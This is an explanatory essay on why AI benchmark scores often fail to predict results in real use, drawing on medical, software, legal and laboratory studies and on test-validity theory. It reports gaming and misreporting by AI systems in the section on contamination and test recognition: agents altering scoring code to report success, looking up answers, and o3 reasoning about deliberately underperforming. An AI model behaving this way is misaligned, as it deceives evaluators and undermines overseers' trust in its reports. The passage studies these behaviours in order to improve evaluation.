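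It can be hard to guess which tasks will have correlated scores. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and extracted eight factors from the results. Two question-answering tests fell under different factors, apparently because one depends on scientific reasoning and the other on finding evidence in a document. So did two tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Yet a test on legal contracts shared a factor with a test of whether two news sentences mean the same thing.

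The true number of abilities may not be eight, because the number of factors depends on the rule analysts choose for when to stop adding them. Maimon and colleagues used a rule that, according to Krakauer, tends to keep too many factors in small samples. Their comparison of two models is useful whatever the right number is. The two models had almost identical ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, but clearly different strengths.

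### What a correlation leaves out

All these correlations show whether a model that ranks low on one task also ranks low on another, but they don't show how hard each task is for models in general. Suppose that every model scores 30 points lower on task A than on task B, and that the pass mark for both is 60. The two sets of scores would be perfectly correlated, yet a model that scored 80 on B would score 50 on A and fail it.

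| Model | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| P | 35 (fail) | 65 (pass) |
| Q | 45 (fail) | 75 (pass) |
| R | 55 (fail) | 85 (pass) |
| S | 65 (pass) | 95 (pass) |

Scores on tasks A and B are perfectly correlated, but three of the four models fail A and pass B. Someone who used A to select models for a job consisting of task B would wrongly reject all three.

Someone who knew about the 30-point gap could still use Task A, because a score of 45 on A would predict exactly 75 on B. But the correlation doesn't show the gap, and the only way to find it is to test some systems on both tasks. The Bayesian example in the last section required similar information about how often fit and unfit systems fail the test.

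Total scores also don't show which questions a model missed. Two models that each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly may miss the same 20 questions or two entirely different sets of 20. In both cases, the models would get the same score on a general factor estimated from totals. A hospital couldn't use that score to learn whether the missed questions are about drug doses or the history of medicine.

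### Jagged capability

Andrej Karpathy has called this unevenness "jagged intelligence." *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2023) showed its effects at work in an experiment where 758 consultants did realistic business tasks, some with access to GPT-4 and others without. The consultants with GPT-4 worked faster and produced better results on a set of product development tasks. But on a task that required combining figures with interview notes, they gave the correct answer 19 percentage points less often than those who worked without it.

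The researchers designed that second task to be difficult for GPT-4, so the experiment can't show how common such tasks are. The model is also several generations old, and a current one might well solve the same case. The finding about the consultants' behaviour seems more lasting. Many of them could have found the right answer unaided, but they accepted the AI's wrong one on a task that looked like others where it had helped. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) cites a later study, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), in which an AI assistant raised the average productivity of customer-support agents, but by very different amounts for different workers and types of problem.

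Models can also be uneven within a single kind of task. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2024) compared the errors that models from several families made on problems such as additions and anagrams with how hard people found each item. Models tended to fail more often on items that people found harder, but even strong models failed some easy items while solving much harder ones. No level of difficulty was low enough for a user to safely stop checking. Success on hard cases therefore doesn't show that a system can be left unsupervised on simple ones.

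More recent results suggest that the strongest models have started to find the same things hard as people do. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests for ten models and compared which versions were hard for the models and for 11 people. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the difficulty ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.72 and 0.79, about as well as people's rankings agreed with each other. For the other eight models, the correlation was near zero or negative. With 11 people and three tests, this is only a hint that reversals may become less common, and it gives little reason to stop testing easy cases.

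### Gans's model of hidden gaps

Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, built a mathematical model of how jagged capability affects the decision to adopt an AI system. He places all possible tasks on a line, with similar tasks close together. At certain points on the line, which he calls knowledge points, the AI has the right answer. Elsewhere, it estimates the answer from the nearest knowledge point on each side.

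The true answer wanders unpredictably between these points, like a random walk, so the estimate gets worse further from them. Gans measures this by the error variance, the average squared error that the AI should expect on a task:

error variance = distance to the left point × distance to the right point ÷ length of the gap

The error variance is zero at a knowledge point and highest in the middle of a gap. It peaks at 1 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 in a gap of length 2 and at 4 × 4 ÷ 8 = 2 in a gap of length 8. Its average over a gap is one-sixth of the gap's length.

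He illustrates the consequences with a bridge whose pylons represent knowledge points and whose spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. Someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this difference the inspection paradox. The formula above gives the corresponding errors.

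| | Short span | Long span | Average over spans | Average over the walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in metres | 2 | 8 | 5 | 6.8 |
| Average error variance | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.83 | 1.13 |

To decide whether to adopt the AI, a user compares the error variance with a tolerance, q, which is higher when mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch. The value of using the AI on a task is 1 − error variance ÷ q, and the value of not using it is zero. Gans first considers a "blind" user, who can't tell where the gaps are and has to use the AI for every task or none. This user should adopt it only if q is at least as large as the average error variance over the walk.

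With a tolerance of 1, a buyer who looked at the average error over spans, 0.83, would adopt the AI. But the average error in use would be 1.13, so the buyer would be worse off than without it. The distortion is larger when knowledge points are scattered completely at random. If there are λ of them per unit of length, the average gap is 1/λ, but the gap around an average task is 2/λ. Gans's adoption threshold is a sixth of the latter, so a blind user should adopt the AI only if q is at least 1/(3λ).

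A user who could see the pylons would do better. With a tolerance of 1, this user could rely on the AI anywhere on the short spans and within about 1.2 metres of either end of a long one. Those stretches cover about 43% of tasks, all of them worth giving to the AI, yet a user who couldn't see the pylons should reject it altogether. Gans uses this to argue that showing people where a system is reliable can be worth as much as improving it. A hospital might do this by testing a scribe separately on each type of consultation.

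Improving the AI everywhere doesn't remove the problem. Doubling the number of pylons in the same pattern cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres and halves the errors, but 80% of the walk is still on the longer spans. This would explain why surprising failures can persist while benchmark scores rise.

The model also helps reconcile the general factor with jagged capability. One system may have more densely packed knowledge points than another, which would make it better on most tests and so produce a general factor, but each system would still have gaps of its own. A failure would then be evidence that the system may have fewer knowledge points overall and that there is probably a wide gap around the failed task. The second inference applies only to similar tasks, because in Gans's model the length of one gap can't be used to predict the lengths of the others.

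### When the bridge argument fails

Whether the average comes out at 5 or 6.8 metres depends on how the tester samples. An engineer who measured the span under each of a thousand randomly chosen steps would get an average of 6.8. Similarly, if a company draws its test items at random from the requests its staff actually send, the test will include tasks in wide gaps as often as staff meet them, so this sampling effect will not make it too optimistic. The difference also disappears when all the gaps are equally long.

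Gans assumes that tasks are spread evenly along the line, regardless of where the knowledge points are. This is doubtful for commercial systems. Developers have good reason to train on the most common requests, which would put more knowledge points where those requests fall on the line. A benchmark of rare and difficult problems might then understate how well the system performs in ordinary use. The direction of the error depends on the benchmark and the job, so lowering every published score would not correct it.

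The model is also theoretical, and nobody has fitted it to the errors of a real system. Tasks don't lie on a line, and it is unclear how to measure the distances between them. The model's practical advice still holds despite these objections, because it is simply to draw test items from the intended use and to report results for each kind of task as well as the average.

### What people expect after one answer

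Unlike the blind user, who knows that there are gaps, real users form expectations from the answers they happen to see. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from one answer to others. They collected about 19,000 judgements across 79 tasks, in which people learned how a question had been answered and said what they then expected on a different question. People generalised consistently enough that software could predict their judgements.

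The models' performance often didn't match these expectations. The researchers found that more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would entrust to them, particularly when mistakes had serious consequences. People have few reasons to rely on a small model that makes frequent mistakes, but a strong model's impressive answers lead them to trust it with questions that it gets wrong.

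Dreyfuss and Raux's *Human Learning about AI* (2024) is a related study with a different design, not a replication. In their experiments, people read too much into an AI's failures on tasks that are easy for humans and its successes on tasks that are hard for humans. Both studies used models that have since been superseded, and the mismatch may be smaller for systems whose errors look more human. But there is no obvious reason to think people's habits of inference have changed as quickly as the models.

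These habits can lead an employer to reject a system for work it could do well because it failed the car-wash question. They can also lead an employer to let the same system file routine documents unchecked because it solved a difficult legal problem. The second mistake is probably harder to notice, because few people see a brilliant answer as a reason for caution.

### Exams written for people

Professional exams for people leave out most of what the job requires. A medical exam doesn't check whether candidates can copy a drug's name from one page to another, because anyone who can answer the other questions can do that too. This connection between skills holds for people, so examiners rely on it without needing to test it. Developers often report that a model has passed a professional exam, and many readers interpret the result much as they would for a human candidate.

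That connection may not hold for models. Ilić and Gignac tried to sort their benchmarks according to a standard theory of human abilities, with separate categories such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. Kearns reports that they couldn't get this structure to fit the models' scores. Models also fail at things that designers of human exams take for granted. One test that Haznitrama and colleagues adapted requires finding tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes already known to be empty. Some models chose boxes that didn't exist, which reflects a problem with reading the picture more than with working memory, the ability the test is meant to measure.

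People and models can find the same task difficult for different reasons. People who took the box test did worse when they had to remember their earlier moves, and were nearly perfect when they could see a list of them. The models had the full list throughout, yet several scored close to zero on the harder version with pictures. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 with only a picture and 0.99 with a picture and a written description. If a person scored 0.63, a psychologist might reasonably suspect a poor memory. GPT-5 more likely had trouble with the picture, and the remedy is to supply the information as text.

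The answer format can affect AI systems' scores even when it makes little difference to people's. On a written version of a pattern-completion test, nine people averaged 43% with multiple-choice questions, and nine others averaged 44% when they had to write the answer. With the same change, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 56% to 39%, while GPT-5 rose from 54% to 61%. Most professional work doesn't come with a list of options, so a multiple-choice exam could rank these two models in the wrong order for a job.

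A model may also have seen the exam questions in training, as leading models had seen some of SWE-bench Verified. Human candidates practise on old papers too, but they can't memorise as much text as a model can. For these reasons, an employer relying on an exam result should also test the easy parts of the job that the exam leaves out. For an AI scribe, this means checking that it copies doses correctly, keeps the patient's words apart from the doctor's, and leaves a field blank when nobody gave the information.

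## How well do benchmark scores predict results in real use?

A hospital that offers patients a chatbot because it did well on a medical exam is assuming that patients will do better with the chatbot than without it. Researchers can check this kind of assumption by giving people the system and comparing their results with its test score. Studies in medicine and software have found results well below the scores. The size of the shortfall depends heavily on what each study counted as success, and some tests underestimate how well a system does in real use.

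### Patients using chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that Bangor University publicised. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about health problems someone might face at home. They agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions. The researchers then recruited 1,298 people in the UK and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a website they trusted.

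| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with the people with chatbots. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right response.

Part of the fall from 95% to 34% may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so a longer answer had a better chance. In conversation, the models suggested 2.21 conditions on average, about a third of them correct, while people listed only 1.33 in their answers. Accuracy in choosing a response, which matters more to a patient, fell by about 12 points. Even when tested without people, the models chose the wrong response more than 40% of the time, and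 the 95% figure does not reflect those errors.

Exam scores did not predict these results well. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 MedQA questions that mentioned the conditions in their scenarios. MedQA is a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, and the models typically scored above 60%, roughly the human pass mark. On some topics a model scored over 80% while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded, and across topics the models' exam scores and users' success rates were largely uncorrelated. This last finding is less certain because one topic had only six exam questions and two others had about ten. Scores based on so few questions depend partly on chance, which could hide some of the correlation.

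The researchers also tried a cheaper substitute for human participants, in which GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients did better than the human participants, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their choice of response also varied far too little, and was either always right or always wrong in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. Their results weakly predicted which scenarios people would respond to correctly, but did not predict which conditions people would identify.

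### Where the answers were lost

Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that in 16 of them, the person's first message left out information the model needed. In seven of those, the person mentioned more symptoms later. The models also handled some messages poorly. For example, two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

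People also failed to use correct suggestions. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations but in only about half as many final answers. Accuracy therefore fell by about 26 points before the model made its suggestions and by roughly 34 points afterwards.

In *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) put the same gap at 61 points and divide it into three parts. They attribute 12 points to patients describing their symptoms less completely than the doctors who wrote the scenarios, 19 to having a back-and-forth conversation instead of asking a single question, and 30 to what patients did with the answer. They argue that no benchmark can capture the last part, because it depends on human behaviour, so measuring it requires a study with real users.

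This breakdown is useful because its parts apply to different products. An AI scribe works from a recording, so patients don't have to decide which symptoms to type, but a doctor still has to notice a wrong drug name in the finished note. A clinic buying a scribe could disregard much of the first 31 points but should worry about something like the last 30.

The participants were paid to imagine being ill, which limits how far the results apply to patients. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to follow the advice, so a real emergency could make the gap smaller or larger.

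### Code that passes the tests

In software, a convenient measure of success in use is whether the people who maintain a published program decide to merge a proposed change, called a pull request, into it. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified instead runs automatic tests on the change. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR asked four maintainers of three programs in the benchmark to review 296 AI-written changes, without telling them who or what had written each one. The changes came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

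Maintainers differ in what they will accept, so METR also gave them 47 changes written by people that had already been merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. On average, the models scored 24 points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the benchmark's.

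Some rejected changes worked but were verbose or ignored the program's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the reported bug. An employer would view these two groups very differently, because untidy code takes up a colleague's time, whereas a fix that doesn't work may reach customers if nobody checks more than the test result.

METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable changes. Each model had one attempt, while a human developer would normally revise the code after comments, and better instructions might have prevented many of the style complaints. The reviewers also had no automatic checks and were judging old bugs. A company whose engineers send work back to the model for correction would probably see a smaller gap than METR found.

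The benchmark still reflected real improvement, since maintainers accepted more changes from the newer models overall. METR estimates that the acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but this difference shrinks and is no longer statistically significant when the comparison includes only models that led the field at release. Someone choosing between an old model and a much newer one could reasonably use SWE-bench Verified as a rough guide, but a score of 60% does not guarantee that a model will resolve 60% of a company's bugs.

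### Legal tools sold as reliable

Lawyers similarly want to know whether a research tool invents cases. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and Surani (2024) describe how companies marketed AI research tools as "eliminating" or avoiding hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements presented as fact. LexisNexis guaranteed "hallucination-free" legal citations. The tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers.

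In a preregistered test, the tools made by LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. GPT-4, a general-purpose model, hallucinated more often, so retrieval did help. Reynolds (2026) observes in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that the vendors had based their claim on how the tools were built.

This evidence differs from that in the medical and software studies. It shows that a test can contradict a sales claim, but it doesn't compare a benchmark with finished legal work. The researchers measured the tools' answers. A lawyer who opens every cited case would catch some of the errors, though one who trusted the guarantee would have had little reason to check.

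### Novices in a laboratory

When the concern is that AI could help people do something dangerous, poor results in real use are reassuring. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners carry out laboratory work that could be misused. Leading models outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, experiment planning and troubleshooting. But a beginner has to know what to ask and then follow the answer by hand over many steps. Earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work were rare, and had ten or fewer participants or covered only short tasks.

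In the trial of 153 participants, 5.2% of those with access to models completed the whole series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The result is reassuring about beginners using models from mid-2025, but it is much weaker evidence about trained biologists or later models.

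The length of the work may be part of the reason. If someone has a 95% chance of getting each of ten steps right and can't recover from a mistake, the chance of finishing all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. A benchmark that tests one step at a time would give a score of 95%. This calculation overstates the problem for work that allows retries, because people and AI agents can often notice a mistake and try again. Retrying is usually not possible after a laboratory sample has been spoiled.

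### A collection of failures

Mondal and Bhardwaj argue in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) that gaps between benchmark scores and results in real use are systematic. Their evidence is 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law. In one, a court sanctioned lawyers who relied on six judicial opinions that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyers had first asked ChatGPT whether the cases existed.

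A good score can mislead in several ways. An algorithm for allocating healthcare predicted patients' costs accurately, but cost was a poor measure of need. Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. Mental-health chatbots reduced symptoms over two or three weeks, but the evidence for longer periods is weak and inconsistent. Systems for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays had learned to recognise features such as the hospital or scanner, so they failed on images from elsewhere.

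Mondal and Bhardwaj collected documented cases in which benchmarks and usefulness diverged, and they describe no search or sampling procedure. Because a benchmark that correctly predicted success would not have qualified, the collection can help explain why the two diverge but not how often. This seriously limits its support for the claim that the gap is systematic.

The cases are also uneven, so the collection is most useful as a list of things to look for. The paper is about generative AI, but its examples include heart-monitor alarms and the COMPAS risk scores for defendants. One entry on AI-written summaries is based on older research on memory and reports no deployment. The main text says that a hospital model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed 67% of cases despite strong internal validation, but the accompanying table describes the external check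 of the same model as showing "high or reasonable" performance. Different parts of the paper give the total number of cases in the collection as 24, 25 and 28.

### What benchmarks leave out of a conversation

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, had two trained coders check whether each of 16 well-known benchmarks scored eight features of an interaction. The features included asking about an unclear request, keeping track of earlier messages and helping the user check the answer. The coders gave a feature 0 if the benchmark did not cover it, 1 if it covered it partly and 2 if it measured it explicitly.

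None of the 16 benchmarks scored whether a model helps the user check its answer. Only one gave even partial credit for letting the user steer how the model works. Four fully tested whether a model keeps track of earlier messages, but they had little else in common. For example, one focused mainly on remembering facts about the user, and another on following a company's policies while using its tools.

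A benchmark built from real conversations can still be a poor predictor of results in real use. WildBench draws on more than a million exchanges between people and chatbots, but it scores only one reply per task. A model could do well on it and still be poor at recovering from a misunderstanding, which is much of what a support agent has to do.

The researchers chose the audit's benchmarks deliberately, and they concede that a different set of features would give different results. The audit also can't show that the missing features matter in use. To explore that, the researchers gave three models 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four sets of instructions, which produced 180 transcripts. Two coders scored each transcript from 0 to 2 without knowing which instructions the model had received. The table gives the average score for helping the user check the answer on the 12 questions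 that left out relevant information.

| Model | No special instructions | Instructed to help the user check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 1.25 | 0.50 |

The same instruction raised Claude Opus 4.7's score to the maximum and left GPT-4o's unchanged. Llama-4-Scout scored lower with it, although the differences between its scores under the four sets of instructions could be due to chance. Like the harness effects on puzzle scores, this suggests that a buyer can't assume a prompt that worked with one model will work with another.

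The experiment is small, and the result for GPT-4o may be less firm than it looks. To illustrate the method, Vishwarupe and colleagues print a separate GPT-4o conversation about taking potassium with a blood pressure drug. Under the checking instruction, the model stated its confidence, listed its assumptions and named a blood test that would settle the question, and the researchers gave it a 2 for doing so. A high score shows only that the model wrote the kind of text the coders looked for. Nobody measured whether people given that text would check more answers or catch more mistakes.

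### Contamination and shortcuts

A high score can also overstate how well a system can do the tested task itself. One cause is contamination, which means that the test items or their answers were in the model's training data. OpenAI found this in SWE-bench Verified. A model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out, and recall won't help with a customer's new problem. Bean and colleagues avoided contamination by writing new scenarios, which is one reason to take their 95% figure for the models alone seriously.

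AI agents, which can browse the web and run programs, can also find answers during the test. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from test logs, which record each step an agent took. Agents in cybersecurity tests found the solutions on blogs, and web-browsing agents went to the site that hosted the benchmark's data. Others looked through a program's saved history and found a later version in which a human had already fixed the bug they were asked to fix. Some altered the scoring code so that it reported success.

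New test items would not have prevented most of this. A tester has to read the logs, or at least search them for visits to suspicious pages and changes to the scoring files. An employer who has only the vendor's final score can't do either, so they can reasonably ask for a sample of the logs too.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Kirgis and colleagues cite 2025 work by Schoen and others on o3, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In one case, o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should therefore get some wrong on purpose. In another, it considered underperforming on a capabilities test but then answered honestly, so its score would have looked normal.

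If a model deliberately does badly on a skill test, the employer misses out on a good tool, but if it does so on a hazard test, it seems less dangerous than it is. A conduct test can also mislead, because a model that recognises the test may follow the rules only while it thinks someone is watching.

Examples like these show that the problem is real, but not how common it is. Counting the transcripts in which a model mentions being tested gives an uncertain answer, because a model might recognise a test without writing that down, and one that mentions it might have behaved the same way regardless. A better check is to disguise some test items as ordinary requests and see whether the model's behaviour changes. This is easier for a company that already has real requests to copy than for a developer testing a model before anyone has used it.

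### When tests understate a system

Kirgis and colleagues also found tests that understated what systems could do. A scoring bug in one set of software tasks led testers to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%, and an overly strict marking rule in another led them to underestimate Claude Opus 4.5's by 17%. In some benchmarks, errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failures, and adding a missing tool often raised scores by more than 10%. Agents in cybersecurity tests kept improving as testers let them generate more text, so a test with a tight computing limit may badly underestimate what an attacker could achieve by letting an agent run longer.

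In the benchmark τ-Bench Airline, an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers according to the company's rules. One of the benchmark's measures counts a task as passed only if the agent succeeds in all five attempts, which is a sensible standard for customer service. One study found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused this measure to understate the agents' ability by nearly 50%.

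The agents may still not have been ready for work, because the researchers also found specific failures in the logs that they think would probably be catastrophic in deployment. In other tests, agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. An airline that adjusted the score upwards would have a better estimate of how often its agent succeeds, but would still not know how much the failures cost.

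SWE-bench Verified may accept some inadequate fixes and reject some correct ones. In METR's study, maintainers turned down many changes that had passed the benchmark's tests, which suggests that scores are too high. The flawed tests found in OpenAI's audit would make scores too low. METR also looked for wrongly rejected solutions and found them for only one of 27 bugs. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding, because OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed. The two kinds of error could partly cancel out in a model's total score, but an employer would still have to find out which of the model's fixes work.

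### Findings from models since replaced

Most of this evidence is about models that few buyers would now choose.

| Study | Systems tested |
|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, in late 2024 |
| Magesh and Surani | Legal research products of 2024 |
| *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* | Models of mid-2025 |
| METR | Five models, the latest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
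| Vishwarupe and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama-4-Scout and Claude Opus 4.7 |

Developers have since released newer models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to treat a single study as evidence about one configuration, not about AI in general. On that view, these studies don't show that a 2026 model would produce the same 61-point gap when given to patients, or that half of its passing code would be unacceptable.

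Some causes of the gap will probably weaken as models improve. Most of the progress METR observed between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, and poor code quality was one of the main reasons maintainers had rejected working changes. Models could also learn to ask patients about symptoms they haven't mentioned, as doctors do, which would recover some of the accuracy lost early in a conversation.

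Other causes have more to do with people. Patients will still leave things out, and some will ignore good advice, however much medical knowledge a model has. Bean and colleagues think newer models will probably do better on medical benchmarks, but they leave open whether users will benefit or the gap will grow. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026), the paper on which Raman and colleagues based their article, addresses the objection that models will eventually become good enough to remove this concern. It argues that high-stakes fields need proper evaluation however capable the model is. That is a good reason to keep testing, but it doesn't show whether the gap will persist.

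Older studies are therefore more useful for deciding what to test than for correcting a new model's score. A hospital considering a current chatbot could give the ten scenarios to a few dozen patients and count how many choose the right response with the chatbot's help. If they do no better than patients using the hospital's website, the chatbot's exam score is not a reason to offer it to patients.

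## What evidence would support a particular use, and how much is enough?

Suppose the hospital runs its small trial and 30 of 40 patients choose the right response with the chatbot's help. That might justify a link on the hospital's website for adults with minor complaints, but it would not justify letting the chatbot decide who gets an ambulance. People who design exams have argued for a century about how to get from a score to a decision, and their methods transfer fairly well to AI systems.

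### Validity arguments

A test's validity depends on how its scores will be used. *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) quotes a definition from three American professional bodies, which describe validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of the scores for a proposed use. A maths exam could therefore be valid for placing pupils in classes but not for setting their teachers' pay.

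The psychologist Samuel Messick did much to establish this view. Testers had traditionally recognised three kinds of validity: content (whether a test covers the subject), criterion (whether it agrees with some outside outcome) and construct (whether it measures the intended ability). In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1994), Messick called this division fragmented and incomplete, particularly because it left out the social consequences of using the scores. He had already written in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990) that validity is "a matter of degree, not all or none".

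Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, developed a procedure for checking it. The tester writes out every inference between the score and the proposed use, along with its assumptions, and then looks for evidence for each. The result is a validity argument, the chain of claims and evidence that leads from a test score to a proposed use of it. For Ontario's AI scribes, the chain would run roughly like this:

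1. The marks reflect how accurate the notes were.
2. A scribe that did well on two recordings would do well on other simulated recordings.
3. It would also do well on real consultations.
4. Doctors would catch most of the errors that remained.
5. The time saved would be worth the harm from the errors they missed.

Supply Ontario had some evidence for the first claim because medical professionals judged the notes, but it had very little for the others. Twenty more recordings would have strengthened the second claim but not the fourth. Kane warns that strong evidence for one part of an argument "does not compensate for weaknesses in other parts".

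Some specialists think this approach uses the word "validity" too broadly. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek argues that the word now covers two incompatible concerns: whether a score means what the tester claims, and whether anyone should use it for a given purpose. He has a point, since a score can measure accuracy very well and still be a bad basis for a purchase. But anyone deciding on deployment needs both kinds of evidence, whatever they call them.

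Claims can easily go beyond the evidence when people interpret a model's predictions and base decisions on them. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, imagine an employer whose model accurately predicts how long employees stay in a job. Managers take a low forecast as a sign of poor diligence, and the employer automatically rejects applicants with low forecasts. The model's accuracy supports the forecast, but not judging applicants' character or rejecting them. Even the forecast is uncertain for new applicants, because the employer only knows how long people stayed if it hired them.

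In a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students, those with access to GPT-4 did better on practice problems but worse than the control group once they had to work without it. The practice scores were a sound measure of what students could do with help, but a school that took them as a measure of learning would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

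### What benchmark designers report

Most people who rely on a benchmark will not build their own validity argument, so they depend on whatever argument its designers provide. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 articles from leading research conferences between 2018 and 2024 that introduced or substantially modified benchmarks for language models. For each article, a team of 29 experts recorded the definition of what was being measured, the choice of tasks, the scoring method and the arguments for the article's claims.

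| What the article did | Share of 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what it was measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measured it | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were of concepts, such as harmlessness, that experts define differently or can't define clearly. Test items were also often chosen for convenience. Bean, Kearns and colleagues give the example of reusing an exam that forbids calculators. Its numbers will have been picked to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

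The lack of statistics is probably the most serious problem for a buyer. If one model scores 82% and another 79% on 200 questions, the difference could easily be due to chance, and five out of six articles don't give the statistics a reader would need to judge whether it is.

The review covers only what authors reported, and a benchmark can be a good measure even if its designers never defended it. It also leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review, including some that buyers see most often. Two reviewers reading the same article agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate. Still, the table gives little reason to assume that a published benchmark comes with the evidence a hospital or law firm needs.

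### Checking whether two studies join up

A firm could try to fill the gaps in an argument by combining studies from different sources. For example, a developer might show that a model answers legal questions well, and a law firm might show that its lawyers catch most mistakes in AI drafts. Reynolds argues that two sound studies of this kind often fail to support the conclusion people draw from combining them, because the second study doesn't start where the first one ends.

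He proposes describing each study by its object (the system tested), population (the rule for which cases count), conditions, outcome and period. Here is how two studies of "legal tasks" might look.

| | Developer's benchmark | Law firm's use |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A particular version of a model | The model, a legal database, the firm's instructions and a reviewing lawyer |
| Population | New questions written to set templates | Two kinds of request from the firm's own records |
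| Conditions | Fixed prompt, tools and scoring | The firm's database and review procedure |
| Outcome | A correct answer | A serious defect left in the final memo |
| Period | The date of the test | The next six months |

Nothing in the two columns matches, so each difference needs separate evidence before the benchmark result can support conclusions about the firm's memos. Using the word "legal" for both does not provide that evidence.

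In Reynolds's example, a model correctly answers 90% of legal questions when the test supplies the relevant text. Separately, lawyers catch 99% of the made-up citations in drafts from an application that searches for cases itself. Suppose the application also overlooks a controlling case, one that a court would have to follow, in 20% of requests. A fifth of the final memos would then have a serious defect, yet both results could still be true, because the benchmark didn't test searching and the lawyers checked only the citations in the drafts. Multiplying the two figures, which gives about 89%, is therefore not a reliable way to estimate how many memos are sound.

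A firm can often avoid the problem by sampling its own requests and measuring the defects that remain in memos after lawyers have reviewed them. Reynolds calls this replacement, because the local study takes the place of the benchmark instead of building on it. The firm learns whether its own workflow is good enough without settling whether the model can "reason about law". It doesn't learn whether the benchmark was a good predictor, because a single system has the same benchmark score for the requests that went well and those that went badly. To find that out, someone would have to run several systems on the same requests.

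Local evidence has the same limits as any other evidence. Mukundan and colleagues point out that a randomised trial in which AI summaries saved doctors time would not show that the summaries preserved their clinical meaning. A summary could change a "possible drug reaction" to a "drug allergy" and still save time. They cite an evaluation of GPT-4 summaries of 100 emergency visits, in which 42% contained made-up information and 47% left out something clinically relevant, although the average potential harm was low.

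### Why a benchmark result and a review result can't simply be multiplied

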